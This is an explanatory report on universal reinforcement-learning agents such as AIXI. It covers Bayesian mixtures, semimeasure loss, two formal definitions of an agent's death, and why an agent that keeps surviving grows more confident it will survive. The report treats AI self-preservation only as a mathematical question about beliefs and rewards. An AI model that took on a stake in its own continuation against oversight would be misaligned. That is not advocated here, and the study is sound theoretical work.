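# Self-preservation in universal agents: does an agent's belief that it will survive grow over time?

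## Universal agents and how they learn

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a learner that can cope with any computable world. It is an ideal that nobody runs in practice, but researchers use it to reason about very capable systems. The agent acts and receives observations and rewards in return. It spreads its belief over a very large class of hypotheses about what produces them, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across those hypotheses. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

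Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, formally defined death for agents of this kind. They argued that an agent that keeps surviving becomes more confident that it will continue to survive, whatever the real danger. How much the agent would give up to survive is a separate question from what it believes, and the answer depends on its rewards. Both questions depend on how AIXI forms beliefs and ranks actions.

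### Actions, percepts and environments

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

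The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given the history, and in the theory an agent is its policy. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities can depend on the whole past but not on the agent's future actions.

Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error) assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, and often that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike drops both assumptions. What happens next can depend on an event from a million steps ago, and the environment can contain traps that the agent never gets out of. Leike still assumes that the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through its actions.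 In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him.

### The mixture and its update

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a countable class of candidates (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν). These weights are all that "belief" means here. Let h stand for the history so far. The agent's overall prediction for a percept e after an action a is then a weighted average:

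ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over every candidate in the class, and w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν. The average ξ is the Bayesian mixture, or simply the mixture. When a percept arrives, every weight changes by the same rule, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write as:

w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

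The new weight is the old weight times the probability the candidate assigned to the percept, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to it. A candidate gains weight exactly when it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did.

Suppose an agent pulls a lever and considers only two possible environments. A pull pays out with probability 0.9 in the "generous" environment and 0.3 in the "stingy" one. The agent starts with a weight of 0.25 on generous and 0.75 on stingy, so the mixture's probability of a payout is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the first pull pays out, the weight of generous rises to 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.45 = 0.5, and the weight of stingy falls to 0.75 × 0.3 ÷ 0.45 = 0.5. A second payout would change the weights to 0.75 for generous and 0.25 for stingy.

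| | Weight of generous | Weight of stingy | Mixture's probability that the next pull pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| After one payout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After two payouts | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both candidates' weights are divided by the same ξ, so it cancels in their ratio. The ratio of generous to stingy began at 1 to 3, and each payout tripled it, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. If the second pull had paid nothing, the ratio would have shrunk by a factor of seven (0.1 against 0.7), and generous would have ended with a weight of 0.125. The agent's choice of action doesn't change the weights, because each environment assigns probabilities only to percepts and takes the action as given.

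### Why simple environments start with more weight

AIXI considers infinitely many environments, so it cannot give them all the same positive weight. Instead, it gives simpler environments more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on some fixed universal computer. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For a string of a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the complexity of its position in a list of all programs that define environments. AIXI sets the prior weight of ν to 2^(−K(ν)).

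Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment ten bits more complex than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This choice of weights is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the underlying method of prediction in 1964. Equivalently, the probability that the resulting mixture gives to a sequence is the probability that the universal computer's output begins with that sequence when its program is made of random bits. A particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n) of being chosen, so short programs dominate, but every program that fits the data contributes something.

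The choice of universal computer affects all these numbers, and Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Every environment in the class still starts with some positive weight, whichever computer is chosen.

### Why the probabilities can add up to less than 1

Some programs stop producing output. For example, a program can print three percepts and then loop forever. A program that uses random bits might print a fourth percept with probability 0.9 and loop forever otherwise. Its probabilities for the possible fourth percepts then add up to only 0.9.

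No algorithm can exclude all such programs beforehand. If a program has printed nothing for a million steps, there is in general no way to tell whether it will ever print the next percept. This is a form of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, which no algorithm can solve. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains why the mixture has to include these programs. Approximating the mixture requires listing its members. An algorithm can list all the probabilistic programs, but it cannot pick out those whose probabilities always add up to 1.

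A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for this shortfall. For every history h and action a, its values for the next percept satisfy

Σ_e ν(e | h, a) ≤ 1

If the sum equals 1 after every history and action, the semimeasure is a proper measure, that is, an ordinary probability distribution. AIXI's class contains all the *lower semicomputable* semimeasures: those that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. The semimeasure loss is whatever is missing at a given step:

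L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

An environment that gives probability 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest has a loss of 0.1 at that step. This report follows Martin and colleagues in defining the loss this way. Wyeth and Hutter instead define it as this figure multiplied by the probability of reaching the history.

As long as the current weights add up to 1, the mixture's loss is the weighted average of its members' losses. If the agent splits its belief equally between a proper measure, which has no loss, and an environment with a loss of 0.1, the mixture has a loss of 0.05. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step, though mathematically it is only missing probability.

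### Reward and the recursive value function

The agent aims at reward over its whole future, and an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. The standard cure is discounting. Each step t gets a weight γ_t, and the weights add up to a finite total, as they do when each is half of the one before. Let Γ_t be the sum of all the weights from step t onwards. The value of taking action a after history h, and following policy π from then on, is

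V(h, a) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · [γ_t · r_t + Γ_(t+1) · V(h, a, e)]

Here r_t is the reward in the percept e, and V(h, a, e) is the value of the history h extended by a and e. The formula is recursive. An action's value is the reward it brings now plus the value of the history it leads to, averaged over the possible percepts. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards are in that range, as they usually are by convention.

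Any missing probability adds nothing to the average, just as a reward of 0 at every later step would. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 always yields a percept, while action 2 yields one with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so at every step half of the remaining weight lies on the current reward. The value of always choosing action 1 satisfies V = ½ · 1 + ½ · V, so V = 1. The value of always choosing action 2 satisfies V = ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · V), so V = 2/3. It would be 2 if action 2 never ended the interaction.

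A second, "iterative" formula for value counts reward only along percept sequences that reach the planning horizon. It agrees with the recursive formula for proper measures but not for semimeasures. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the recursive formula maximises expected reward and the iterative one does not.

Three agents use the recursive formula and differ only in the probabilities they put into it. AIμ uses the true environment μ, which it knows from the start, so it has nothing to learn. AIξ uses a mixture ξ over a countable class of environments. AIXI is the special case of AIξ in which the class contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures and the prior weights are 2^(−K(ν)). In front of the generous lever, AIμ expects a payout with probability 0.9 on the first pull, while the AIξ of the worked example starts at 0.45 and has to learn the higher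 probability from experience. When AIξ plans ahead, it uses the weights it would have after each possible percept, so the value of an action already includes the usefulness of what AIξ might learn from it.

### What the agent learns, and where

Suppose that the true environment μ is a member of the class and a proper measure. The central convergence theorem then states that, with probability 1,

ξ(e_t | h, a_t) − μ(e_t | h, a_t) → 0 as t → ∞

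where h is the history up to step t. The mixture's predictions approach those of the true environment. A stronger version, which Meulemans and colleagues trace to a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins from 1962, covers the whole future at once: under the agent's own policy, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any future event also goes to zero.

The update rule shows why a result like this must hold. At each step, the weight of μ is multiplied by the ratio of μ's probability for the percept to ξ's. No weight can exceed 1, so the product of these ratios can never exceed 1/w(μ), however long the agent lives. If the mixture kept predicting worse than μ, the product would eventually exceed this limit. In the lever example, if the generous environment is the true one, the limit is 4, and the product is already 3 after two payouts.

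For AIXI, the expected squared differences between ξ and a computable proper measure μ, summed over all time, are at most ln 2 · K(μ). Martin and colleagues use this bound in their proofs. For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound is about 69, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most about 6,900 steps, even if the agent lives forever. The bound does not determine when those steps occur.

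This guarantee covers only on-sequence beliefs, which are about actions the agent actually takes, and not off-sequence beliefs, which are about actions it does not take. An agent that expects little from a second lever may never pull it, and so never learn that it was the better one. Leike notes that the agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but this does not make that policy the best available.

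The theorem also requires μ to be in the class. Leike considers this a weak assumption for a class as large as AIXI's, because quantum mechanics and general relativity, as physicists currently state them, are computable theories, and nothing suggests that the physical universe is incomputable. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that a world containing another AIXI falls outside the class, because AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its policy exactly. Leike and Hutter prove a weaker result for a version of AIXI whose value falls short of the best by less than some margin fixed in advance. For this version, there is a program whose output eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. AIXI is a theoretical model, so theorems about its beliefs apply to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles AIXI.

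## What death means for an agent that only receives percepts

In the theory, a universal agent has no body. It only sends out actions and receives percepts, so its death must be defined in those terms. Martin and colleagues offer two definitions. In the first, the percepts stop. In the second, the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. The two are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided the repeated percept carries a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that AIXI's missing probability has much to do with danger.

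### When the percepts stop

Under the first definition, the agent dies at step t if it takes an action a_t and the environment μ returns no percept. The probability of this is the semimeasure loss L_μ(h, a_t). Martin and colleagues call this death because a policy needs a history ending in a percept to pick an action, so without the percept e_t the agent cannot act again.

The agent dies only if the next percept never comes. Time steps count exchanges of actions and percepts, not seconds, so if someone switched the machine off after an action and restarted it a century later with the next percept, the model would contain no gap and the agent would not have died.

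The definition can express any pattern of danger. The risk might be 1% at every step, or rise with age, or come only from an action that the agent has already taken twice. For each pattern, there are infinitely many semimeasures whose losses match it exactly, because the losses fix only how much probability is missing and leave open how the rest is divided among the percepts.

An agent that does not know μ uses the mixture's loss L_ξ(h, a) to estimate its probability of dying at the next step. This loss is the probability the agent gives to receiving no further percept after its next action.

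### When the percepts never change again

The second definition is closer to how a programmer might model death. The agent enters a death-state, which it can never leave and in which it receives the same percept at every step. The general theory uses histories instead of states, so Martin and colleagues define the death-state through a special death-percept e^d. The agent is in the death-state at time t if the environment assigns probability 1 to e^d at every step from t onwards, whatever actions the agent takes. The agent dies at the step when it enters the death-state.

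The observation in e^d can be anything because the agent can no longer use it, but the reward matters because an agent planning ahead counts it at every step after death.

An environment could contain both kinds of death at once: a death-state, and some missing probability as well. To show that this is harmless, Martin and colleagues give a recipe that turns any environment μ with missing probability into an environment μ′ that has none and has a death-state instead:

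1. Add a death-percept e^d that μ never produces, and give it a reward of 0.
2. As long as e^d has not appeared, keep μ's probability for every ordinary percept.
3. Give e^d whatever probability is missing, L_μ(h, a).
4. Once e^d has appeared, give it a probability of 1 at every later step, whatever the agent does.

If μ gives two percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the death-percept e^d gets the missing 0.1. The probabilities then sum to 1, as they do after every history, so μ′ is a proper measure. The death-percept has to be new because if μ could already produce it, the fourth step would turn a harmless percept into a fatal one.

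Theorem 5 in the 2016 paper states that every policy has the same value in μ as in μ′. The proof is short. Unrolling the recursive value function gives one long sum over future steps k and over the possible runs of percepts up to each of them:

V_μ(h) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_(k ≥ t) Σ_(e_t … e_k) γ_k · r_k · μ(e_t … e_k | h, a_t … a_k)

In the same sum for μ′, a run without a death-percept has the same probability as in μ, so it contributes the same amount. Any other run with positive probability must end in a death-percept, because the death-state has no exit. Its last reward r_k is 0, so it contributes nothing. The sum for μ′ therefore equals the sum for μ.

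One must also extend the policy to histories that contain e^d, but any extension will do because actions after those histories change nothing. Every policy keeps its value, so an agent that maximises value behaves identically in the two environments.

### The zero that nobody wrote down

The two-action example of Wyeth and Hutter, which they call the "perilous" environment, makes the theorem concrete. There, always choosing the safe action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2, which pays 2 or ends the interaction with equal chances, is worth 2/3. Suppose that the agent knows the environment and always chooses action 2. In the death-state version of the environment, its prospects look like this:

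| Step | Discount weight | Chance that the agent is still alive and receives 2 | Chance that it is in the death-state and receives 0 | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/32 |

Each entry in the last column is a quarter of the one above it, so the series sums to (1/2) ÷ (1 − 1/4) = 2/3. The policy has the same value in the original environment, as the theorem requires.

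The reward of 0 is essential here. If the death-state instead gave a reward of d at every step, the fourth column would also contribute to the value. The chance of being dead times the discount weight, summed over all steps, is 2/3, so always choosing action 2 would have a value of 2/3 + (2/3)·d. At d = 1/2 this equals 1, and the two policies tie. The agent in the original environment therefore acts exactly as if d were 0.

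Death has a value of 0 for such an agent because missing probability adds nothing to the sum in its value function. Martin and colleagues point out that this zero isn't specified anywhere in the agent. Its percepts include no death-percept, and its rewards need not include 0. So an agent can weigh the risk of death correctly, by its own standards, without any representation of death that its designers could find by inspecting it. Whether a value of 0 makes death attractive or repellent depends on the other rewards.

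The result also depends on the recursive value function, because the two definitions of death would disagree under the iterative one. With the iterative value function, if an agent dies before the planning horizon, the rewards it earned earlier don't count. In the perilous environment, with a horizon of ten steps, an agent that always chooses action 2 reaches the horizon with probability 1/1024, and the iterative value of its policy is about 0.002. That value goes to 0 as the horizon grows. Under the death-state definition, every run reaches the horizon, and the iterative value tends to 2/3.

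Martin and colleagues are more confident that they have captured something general about death because two such different formalisms agree. This seems a little generous, since they built μ′ to match μ's probabilities and chose the death-reward that makes the values match as well. The theorem shows that the value function already treats an ending as an eternity of zero rewards, but it is not independent evidence that an ending in the mathematics corresponds to an agent's death. They do caution that universal agents are incomputable and that agents people actually build may behave differently.

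### Does missing probability track danger?

If the true environment stops sending percepts, the agent does nothing more, so calling that death is reasonable. Treating the probability missing from AIXI's beliefs as a belief that it will die is more doubtful, because the programs behind that missing probability can stop for reasons unrelated to any danger.

The literal reading, which treats the loss as a chance of ending, is at least coherent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty sequence a probability of 1 corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences. Under that distribution, the probability that a sequence ends right after the string x equals the semimeasure's loss at x. Hay's *Universal semimeasures* (2007) had already matched semimeasures to distributions of this kind.

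But a semimeasure's missing probability doesn't have to represent death. A simple semimeasure from Wyeth and Hutter assigns probability 1/4 to a first bit of 0 and 1/4 to a first bit of 1, and loses no probability after that. It could describe a machine that has an even chance of never starting and produces random bits if it does start. It could also describe a forecaster that has committed only half of its probability and has no opinion about the other half.

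Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. Wyeth argues against the death reading at more length in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal essay that preceded their paper. He calls the reading "flawed in both directions" because the loss can be large when nothing threatens the agent, and the agent can foresee its own destruction without any loss.

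The first direction follows from the preference for simple programs. A program that behaves like a good model of the world and then halts has to specify when to halt. This takes few bits if it halts after exactly one million percepts, because one million has a short description, but about twenty bits if it halts after 739,204. The mixture therefore assigns a higher probability to ending after histories that are simple to describe. The point of an agent's destruction may well be simple to describe, since destruction happens only once and is easy to single out. But so are many other points, such as a robot's millionth percept, when nothing makes its motors more likely to fail.

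A program can go on producing percepts after the agent's machinery is gone. It might output darkness forever, as from a broken camera, or it might output events that the agent's actions no longer influence. Either way, AIXI could predict that its influence will end without assigning any probability to the percepts ending. This resembles the death-state, except that the percepts need not all be the same and their rewards need not be 0.

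The essay also questions whether AIXI "believes" that the world is one of its programs. The mixture can instead be read as a way of pooling forecasts, in which each program gains weight by predicting well and none has to be true. On that reading, a program that stops just makes no more forecasts. This matters more because the mixture's loss, L_ξ, includes the loss from every program that stalls, whether or not the program describes a real ending.

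The death reading still has some merit. It treats each program as a complete account of what the agent will ever perceive, which is how one ordinarily treats a hypothesis in Bayesian reasoning. It also lets the agent assign a value to an interaction that ends. Anyone who rejects this reading has to replace the missing probability with something else.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter turn to imprecise probability, a field that allows an agent's information to be too incomplete to settle on one probability distribution. The agent then holds a whole set of distributions, called a credal set. For a semimeasure ν, the set contains every ordinary distribution p for which

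p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

This set is the *core* of ν. Every distribution in the core keeps the probability that ν has assigned, and the distributions differ only in where they put the remainder. If ν loses some probability after a history h, each distribution spreads that amount in its own way over the infinite continuations of h. For the semimeasure that assigns 1/4 to each first bit, the probability that the first bit is 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4 across the core.

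A set of distributions does not yet tell an agent what to do, because an action can have a different expected reward under each of them. The rule that the paper examines is the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a payoff f that is never negative, the integral is

∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

A standard way to compute the expected value of f under an ordinary distribution is to add up, over all levels b, the probability that the payoff reaches b. The Choquet integral uses the same formula with a semimeasure in place of the distribution. For bounded payoffs and semimeasures of the kind AIXI uses, the result equals the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the core gives. An agent that maximises it therefore assumes the worst about whatever the semimeasure leaves undetermined. Wyeth's essay describes an adversary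 called Murphy, who receives the missing probability at each point and spreads it over the continuations in whatever way hurts the agent most.

Suppose a bet pays 8 if the first bit is 1 and 4 if it is 0, and the semimeasure again assigns 1/4 to each bit. If the missing half is the probability that the sequence ends before the first bit, the bet is worth (1/4)·8 + (1/4)·4 = 3. If the missing half represents ignorance, the worst case assigns all of it to the outcome that pays 4, and the bet is worth (1/4)·8 + (3/4)·4 = 5. The Choquet formula also gives 4 + 1 = 5, because the payoff is certain to reach every level up to 4 and has an assured probability of 1/4 of reaching the levels from 4 to 8.

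In the standard setting, this pessimism does not change AIXI's behavior. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value function for every policy. The worst possible continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step, which has the same value that the recursive formula assigns to death. An agent that assigns value 0 to death and an agent that expects the worst where its models make no predictions therefore rank all policies alike, and an observer could not tell them apart by their choices.

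The perilous environment violates the condition because its only rewards are 1 and 2, so even Murphy cannot give a reward below 1 per step. Always choosing action 2 therefore has the same value as it would with a death-state whose reward is d = 1, which is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. This exceeds the value of 1 from action 1, so the agent would now prefer the dangerous action. The two readings also differ when rewards can be negative.

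Wyeth and Hutter find a technical advantage in interpreting the missing probability as ignorance rather than death. For a large class of goals, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below, with estimates that only rise. The death interpretation does not guarantee this when finite histories have values of their own. The probability of ending at a history is then the difference between two quantities that a program can approximate only from below, so it can rise or fall as both estimates improve. The advantage is modest, because Leike and Hutter's program, whose output eventually settles on near-optimal actions, works without it. Ease of computation is also not evidence for either interpretation.

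Treating the gap as unknown has more support than assuming the worst about it. Wyeth is more committed to regarding the gap as imprecise and sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism. One commenter on the essay replies that an agent can steer only what it can predict, so whatever it is ignorant of will turn out about average, which is much worse than what it could have arranged. That argument supports some pessimism, but it hardly justifies assuming the worst case every time.

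Wyeth offers a more technical argument of his own in a footnote. If the worst continuation of a simple history is computable and does not depend on the agent's actions, a short program can predict normally up to that history and produce the worst continuation afterwards. AIXI's prior then gives that program considerable weight. But he notes that the same reasoning can work for the best continuation. It might equally lead to a rule that weighs the best case against the worst.

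### Sharing out the missing probability

A simpler response to ignorance is to rescale what is left. Solomonoff normalisation divides each probability by the sum of all of them:

ν_norm(e | h, a) = ν(e | h, a) / Σ_e′ ν(e′ | h, a)

If the loss is the probability of death, dividing by 1 minus the loss gives the probability of each percept given that the agent survives the step. If the loss instead represents ignorance, the division reassigns the missing probability to the hypotheses that still make predictions.

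For example, a mixture might contain two hypotheses of equal weight. The first assigns probability 0.8 to a payout and 0.2 to no payout. The second assigns 0.1 to each, leaving 0.8 missing. The mixture then assigns 0.45 to a payout and 0.15 to no payout, with 0.40 missing, and normalisation turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. The first hypothesis has more influence on the normalised result because none of its probability is missing.

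Wyeth suggests that it might be more natural to normalise each hypothesis separately. The second hypothesis would then give a payout a probability of 0.5, and if both hypotheses kept their weights, the mixture would give it 0.65. Both methods redistribute the missing probability, but they lead to different predictions about the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter therefore see no canonical way to redistribute it, and none that a program could approximate from below.

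A result about prediction favours normalisation. Some sequences contain a regular pattern in certain bits while an adversary picks the others. The normalised universal distribution can learn to predict the regular bits, whereas the version with missing probability can fail. Wyeth thinks the ignorance reading explains this, because if the missing probability was never a forecast of anything, an agent loses nothing by putting it to use. That is a fair point when the bits never stop, as in the test sequences. Any probability set aside for an ending is wasted on such sequences, so the result cannot show that it would also be wasted on an agent that might die.

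The values below are for an agent that always chooses action 2 in the perilous environment, under each reading. Always choosing action 1 has value 1 under every reading.

| What happens to the missing probability | Value of always choosing action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction ends | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| The worst possible rewards follow (1 per step) | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalisation shares it among the remaining percepts | 2 | Action 2 |

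Another way to fill the gap comes from work on agents that reason about each other. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues build on this device to let universal agents predict one another consistently.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains how a reflective oracle handles missing probability. One asks the oracle whether a given program will output 1 with probability above some threshold p. Suppose the program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the program output 1 with some fixed probability q between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0 with probability 1 − q, so the two probabilities sum to 1. In imprecise probability, this amounts to picking one distribution from the core,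 the set of distributions that give each output at least the probability the program gives it. The definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which one, so two oracles may divide the missing 0.2 differently.

### Whether a universal agent needs semimeasures

The standard textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), leaves the matter open. According to Wyeth and Hutter, it offers several conjectures and suggestions, some of which they develop in their own work. One suggestion is to include finite sequences among the possible outcomes, which is the mathematical basis of the death reading. Another is a way of taking expectations with respect to a semimeasure, which is a starting point for the other reading. One version of this method is a special case of the Choquet integral.

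Wyeth's August 2026 post *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* describes a mixture that covers every computable proper measure and has no missing probability to interpret. No algorithm can pick out the programs whose probabilities always add up to 1, so the construction repairs the faulty programs instead.

The algorithm reads each program's output as a growing list of constraints on the probabilities of strings. It checks that successive estimates narrow as they should and that the constraints are consistent. If a program fails a check or stalls, the algorithm adds no further constraints from it. Some proper measure still satisfies the finitely many constraints already in place, and a fixed rule selects one, such as the measure that puts as much probability as possible on the alphabetically earliest strings. If a program already computes a proper measure, the algorithm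 leaves that measure unchanged. The mixture averages the resulting measures with weights that add up to exactly 1.

This approach is computable only in a weaker sense. An algorithm cannot determine whether a program that has stopped producing output has stalled or is merely slow, so its estimates may rise or fall as more output arrives, though they eventually converge. AIXI's mixture allows estimates that only rise, called approximation from below, for the prior probability of a whole sequence, but not for the probability of the next percept given the past, which an agent needs in order to learn and plan. Wyeth therefore argues that giving up approximation from below may be only a small loss.

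If the construction is right, semimeasures result from insisting on approximation from below and are not needed to learn every computable world. The post has not been peer reviewed, and Wyeth himself allows a small chance of errors. Hutter and a co-author had earlier conjectured that no such mixture was possible, although Hutter also helped work out the new algorithm. The post deals with predicting sequences and mentions AIXI only as a possible application. The two mixtures are not interchangeable, because on some infinite sequences one predicts better than the other.

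An agent that used the new mixture would assign zero probability to the percepts stopping at any step. It could still assign probability to death in the second sense. If μ is computable, its death-state version μ′ is a computable proper measure, so the mixture would include it. The agent would then predict death as it predicts any other percept, and each hypothesis would have to specify the reward in the death-state. AIXI as Hutter defined it still uses semimeasures, and the theorems of Martin and colleagues about belief in survival concern the probability missing from them.

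## Why surviving raises the belief in survival

Martin and colleagues summarise their result about learning by saying that "the agent's posterior belief that it will survive increases over time." This can mean that the agent comes to favour a safe hypothesis over a particular risky one (Theorem 10 in their paper), that it gives a lower and lower probability to dying at the next step (Theorems 9 and 11), or that it grows more confident of never dying at all. No theorem in the paper covers the third meaning, but a short argument does.

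In a small example, an agent has a single action and always receives the same percept while it lives. The true environment, μ, has a 10% chance of death at every step, so the percept has probability 0.9 under μ. The normalised counterpart, μ_norm, rescales this probability to 1. The agent considers only these two environments and starts with a weight of 0.5 on each.

After the agent survives n steps, the ratio of the weight of μ to the weight of μ_norm is 0.9^n. The agent's estimated probability of dying at the next step is 10% of the weight of μ. Its belief that it will never die equals the weight of μ_norm, because under μ it eventually dies with probability 1.

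| Steps survived | Next-step death estimate | Belief in never dying | Share of agents in the risky world still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 52.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 74% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The true risk is 10% in every row. If 1,000 such agents start in each world, then after 50 steps all 1,000 in the safe world are alive, along with about 5 in the risky one. An agent that knows only that it has lived 50 steps should therefore assign a probability of 1,000/1,005, or about 99.5%, to being in the safe world. The 5 survivors in the risky world reason the same way and wrongly conclude that they are almost certainly in the safe one.

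### The risky environment loses ground with every risk survived

Normalisation divides μ's probability for each percept by 1 − L_μ(h, a), the true chance of surviving the step. When a percept e arrives, the update rule multiplies the ratio of the two weights by the ratio of the probabilities that μ and μ_norm gave to e, which is exactly that chance:

w(μ | h, a, e) / w(μ_norm | h, a, e) = (1 − L_μ(h, a)) · w(μ | h) / w(μ_norm | h)

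This is a slightly sharper form of Theorem 10. The paper's proof uses only the fact that the factor on the right is at most 1, but the definition of normalisation gives its exact value. The ratio therefore stays the same at steps with no risk of death and falls at every step where the agent could have died but did not, whichever percept arrives.

The ratio after t steps is the initial ratio times the product of all the survival chances so far. In the example, that product is also the share of agents still alive in the risky world. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of them are left, and the odds on the risky world are about 0.005 to 1. Each survival is stronger evidence against μ when it was less likely under μ.

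Martin and colleagues attribute this to an "observation selection effect", because only the agent's death could favour μ over μ_norm, and the agent cannot learn from its death. This is consistent with the rules of probability. Before its first step, the agent expects to die with probability 0.05. If it could observe its death, the weight of μ would rise to 1, and if it survives, the weight falls to about 0.474. The expected weight is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.474 = 0.5, the same as the starting weight, but agents that are still alive have only seen the weight fall.

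A prior that favours the risky environment delays this process but cannot stop it while the risk stays constant. Suppose μ_norm is ten bits more complex than μ, so it starts with about a thousandth of μ's weight. It overtakes μ after 66 survived steps if the risk is 10% per step, and after about 7 million if the risk is one in a million.

The effect also occurs without averaging over hypotheses. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, study predictors that use only the single hypothesis with the highest product of prior weight and probability of the data. With the ten-bit handicap, such a predictor would put the risk at the correct 10% for the first 65 survived steps and at zero from the 66th on. The mixture would put it at about 5% at that point, and falling. Using only the best hypothesis makes the change abrupt, but the agent ends up with the same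 belief.

Theorem 10 is more limited than its wording may suggest, because a ratio that never rises need not go to zero. Suppose the risk of death fades over time, from 1/4 at the first step to 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The survival chances then multiply to 1/2, so half of the agents in this risky environment, μ, live forever. A surviving agent that began with equal weights on the two environments still has a weight of 1/3 on μ in the limit. Its beliefs are still sound, since the two environments make nearly identical predictions by then.

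The theorem also compares only two hypotheses. In a larger class, both can gain weight at the expense of others, so the agent's overall estimate of danger can rise for a while even as this ratio falls.

### The next-step death estimate goes to zero

By Theorem 9, if μ is computable and safe, then L_ξ tends to 0 with μ-probability 1, whatever actions the agent takes. The agent therefore correctly loses any belief it began with that it might die. The proof uses the convergence theorem for mixtures, which applies because μ is a proper measure. The mixture's probability for each percept approaches the true one, and since there are finitely many possible percepts, the sums over percepts approach each other too. The true sum is 1 at every step, so the mixture's sum tends to 1 and its loss tends to 0.

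Theorem 11 reaches the same limit for a risky environment. The convergence theorem no longer applies, because μ is not a proper measure. The proof compares the mixture with μ_norm instead. Let d_t be the total squared difference between their predictions at step t:

d_t = Σ_e (μ_norm(e | h, a_t) − ξ(e | h, a_t))²

The argument then has four steps.

1. Rescaling only ever raises probabilities, so every history is at least as probable under μ_norm as under μ. The expected value of d_t under μ, where dead agents count as zero, is therefore at most its expected value under μ_norm.
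2. If μ is computable, so is μ_norm. It is then a proper measure in AIXI's class with a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ_norm)), and the Solomonoff bound applies to it. Summed over all time, the expected value of d_t under μ_norm is at most ln 2 · K(μ_norm).
3. A sum of non-negative terms with a finite expected value is itself finite with probability 1, so its terms must go to zero. Hence d_t tends to 0.
4. The probabilities of μ_norm add up to 1, so L_ξ is the sum over percepts of μ_norm(e | h, a_t) − ξ(e | h, a_t). Each of these differences tends to 0, and L_ξ with them.

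In symbols, the first two steps are

Σ_t E_μ[d_t] ≤ Σ_t E_μnorm[d_t] ≤ ln 2 · K(μ_norm)

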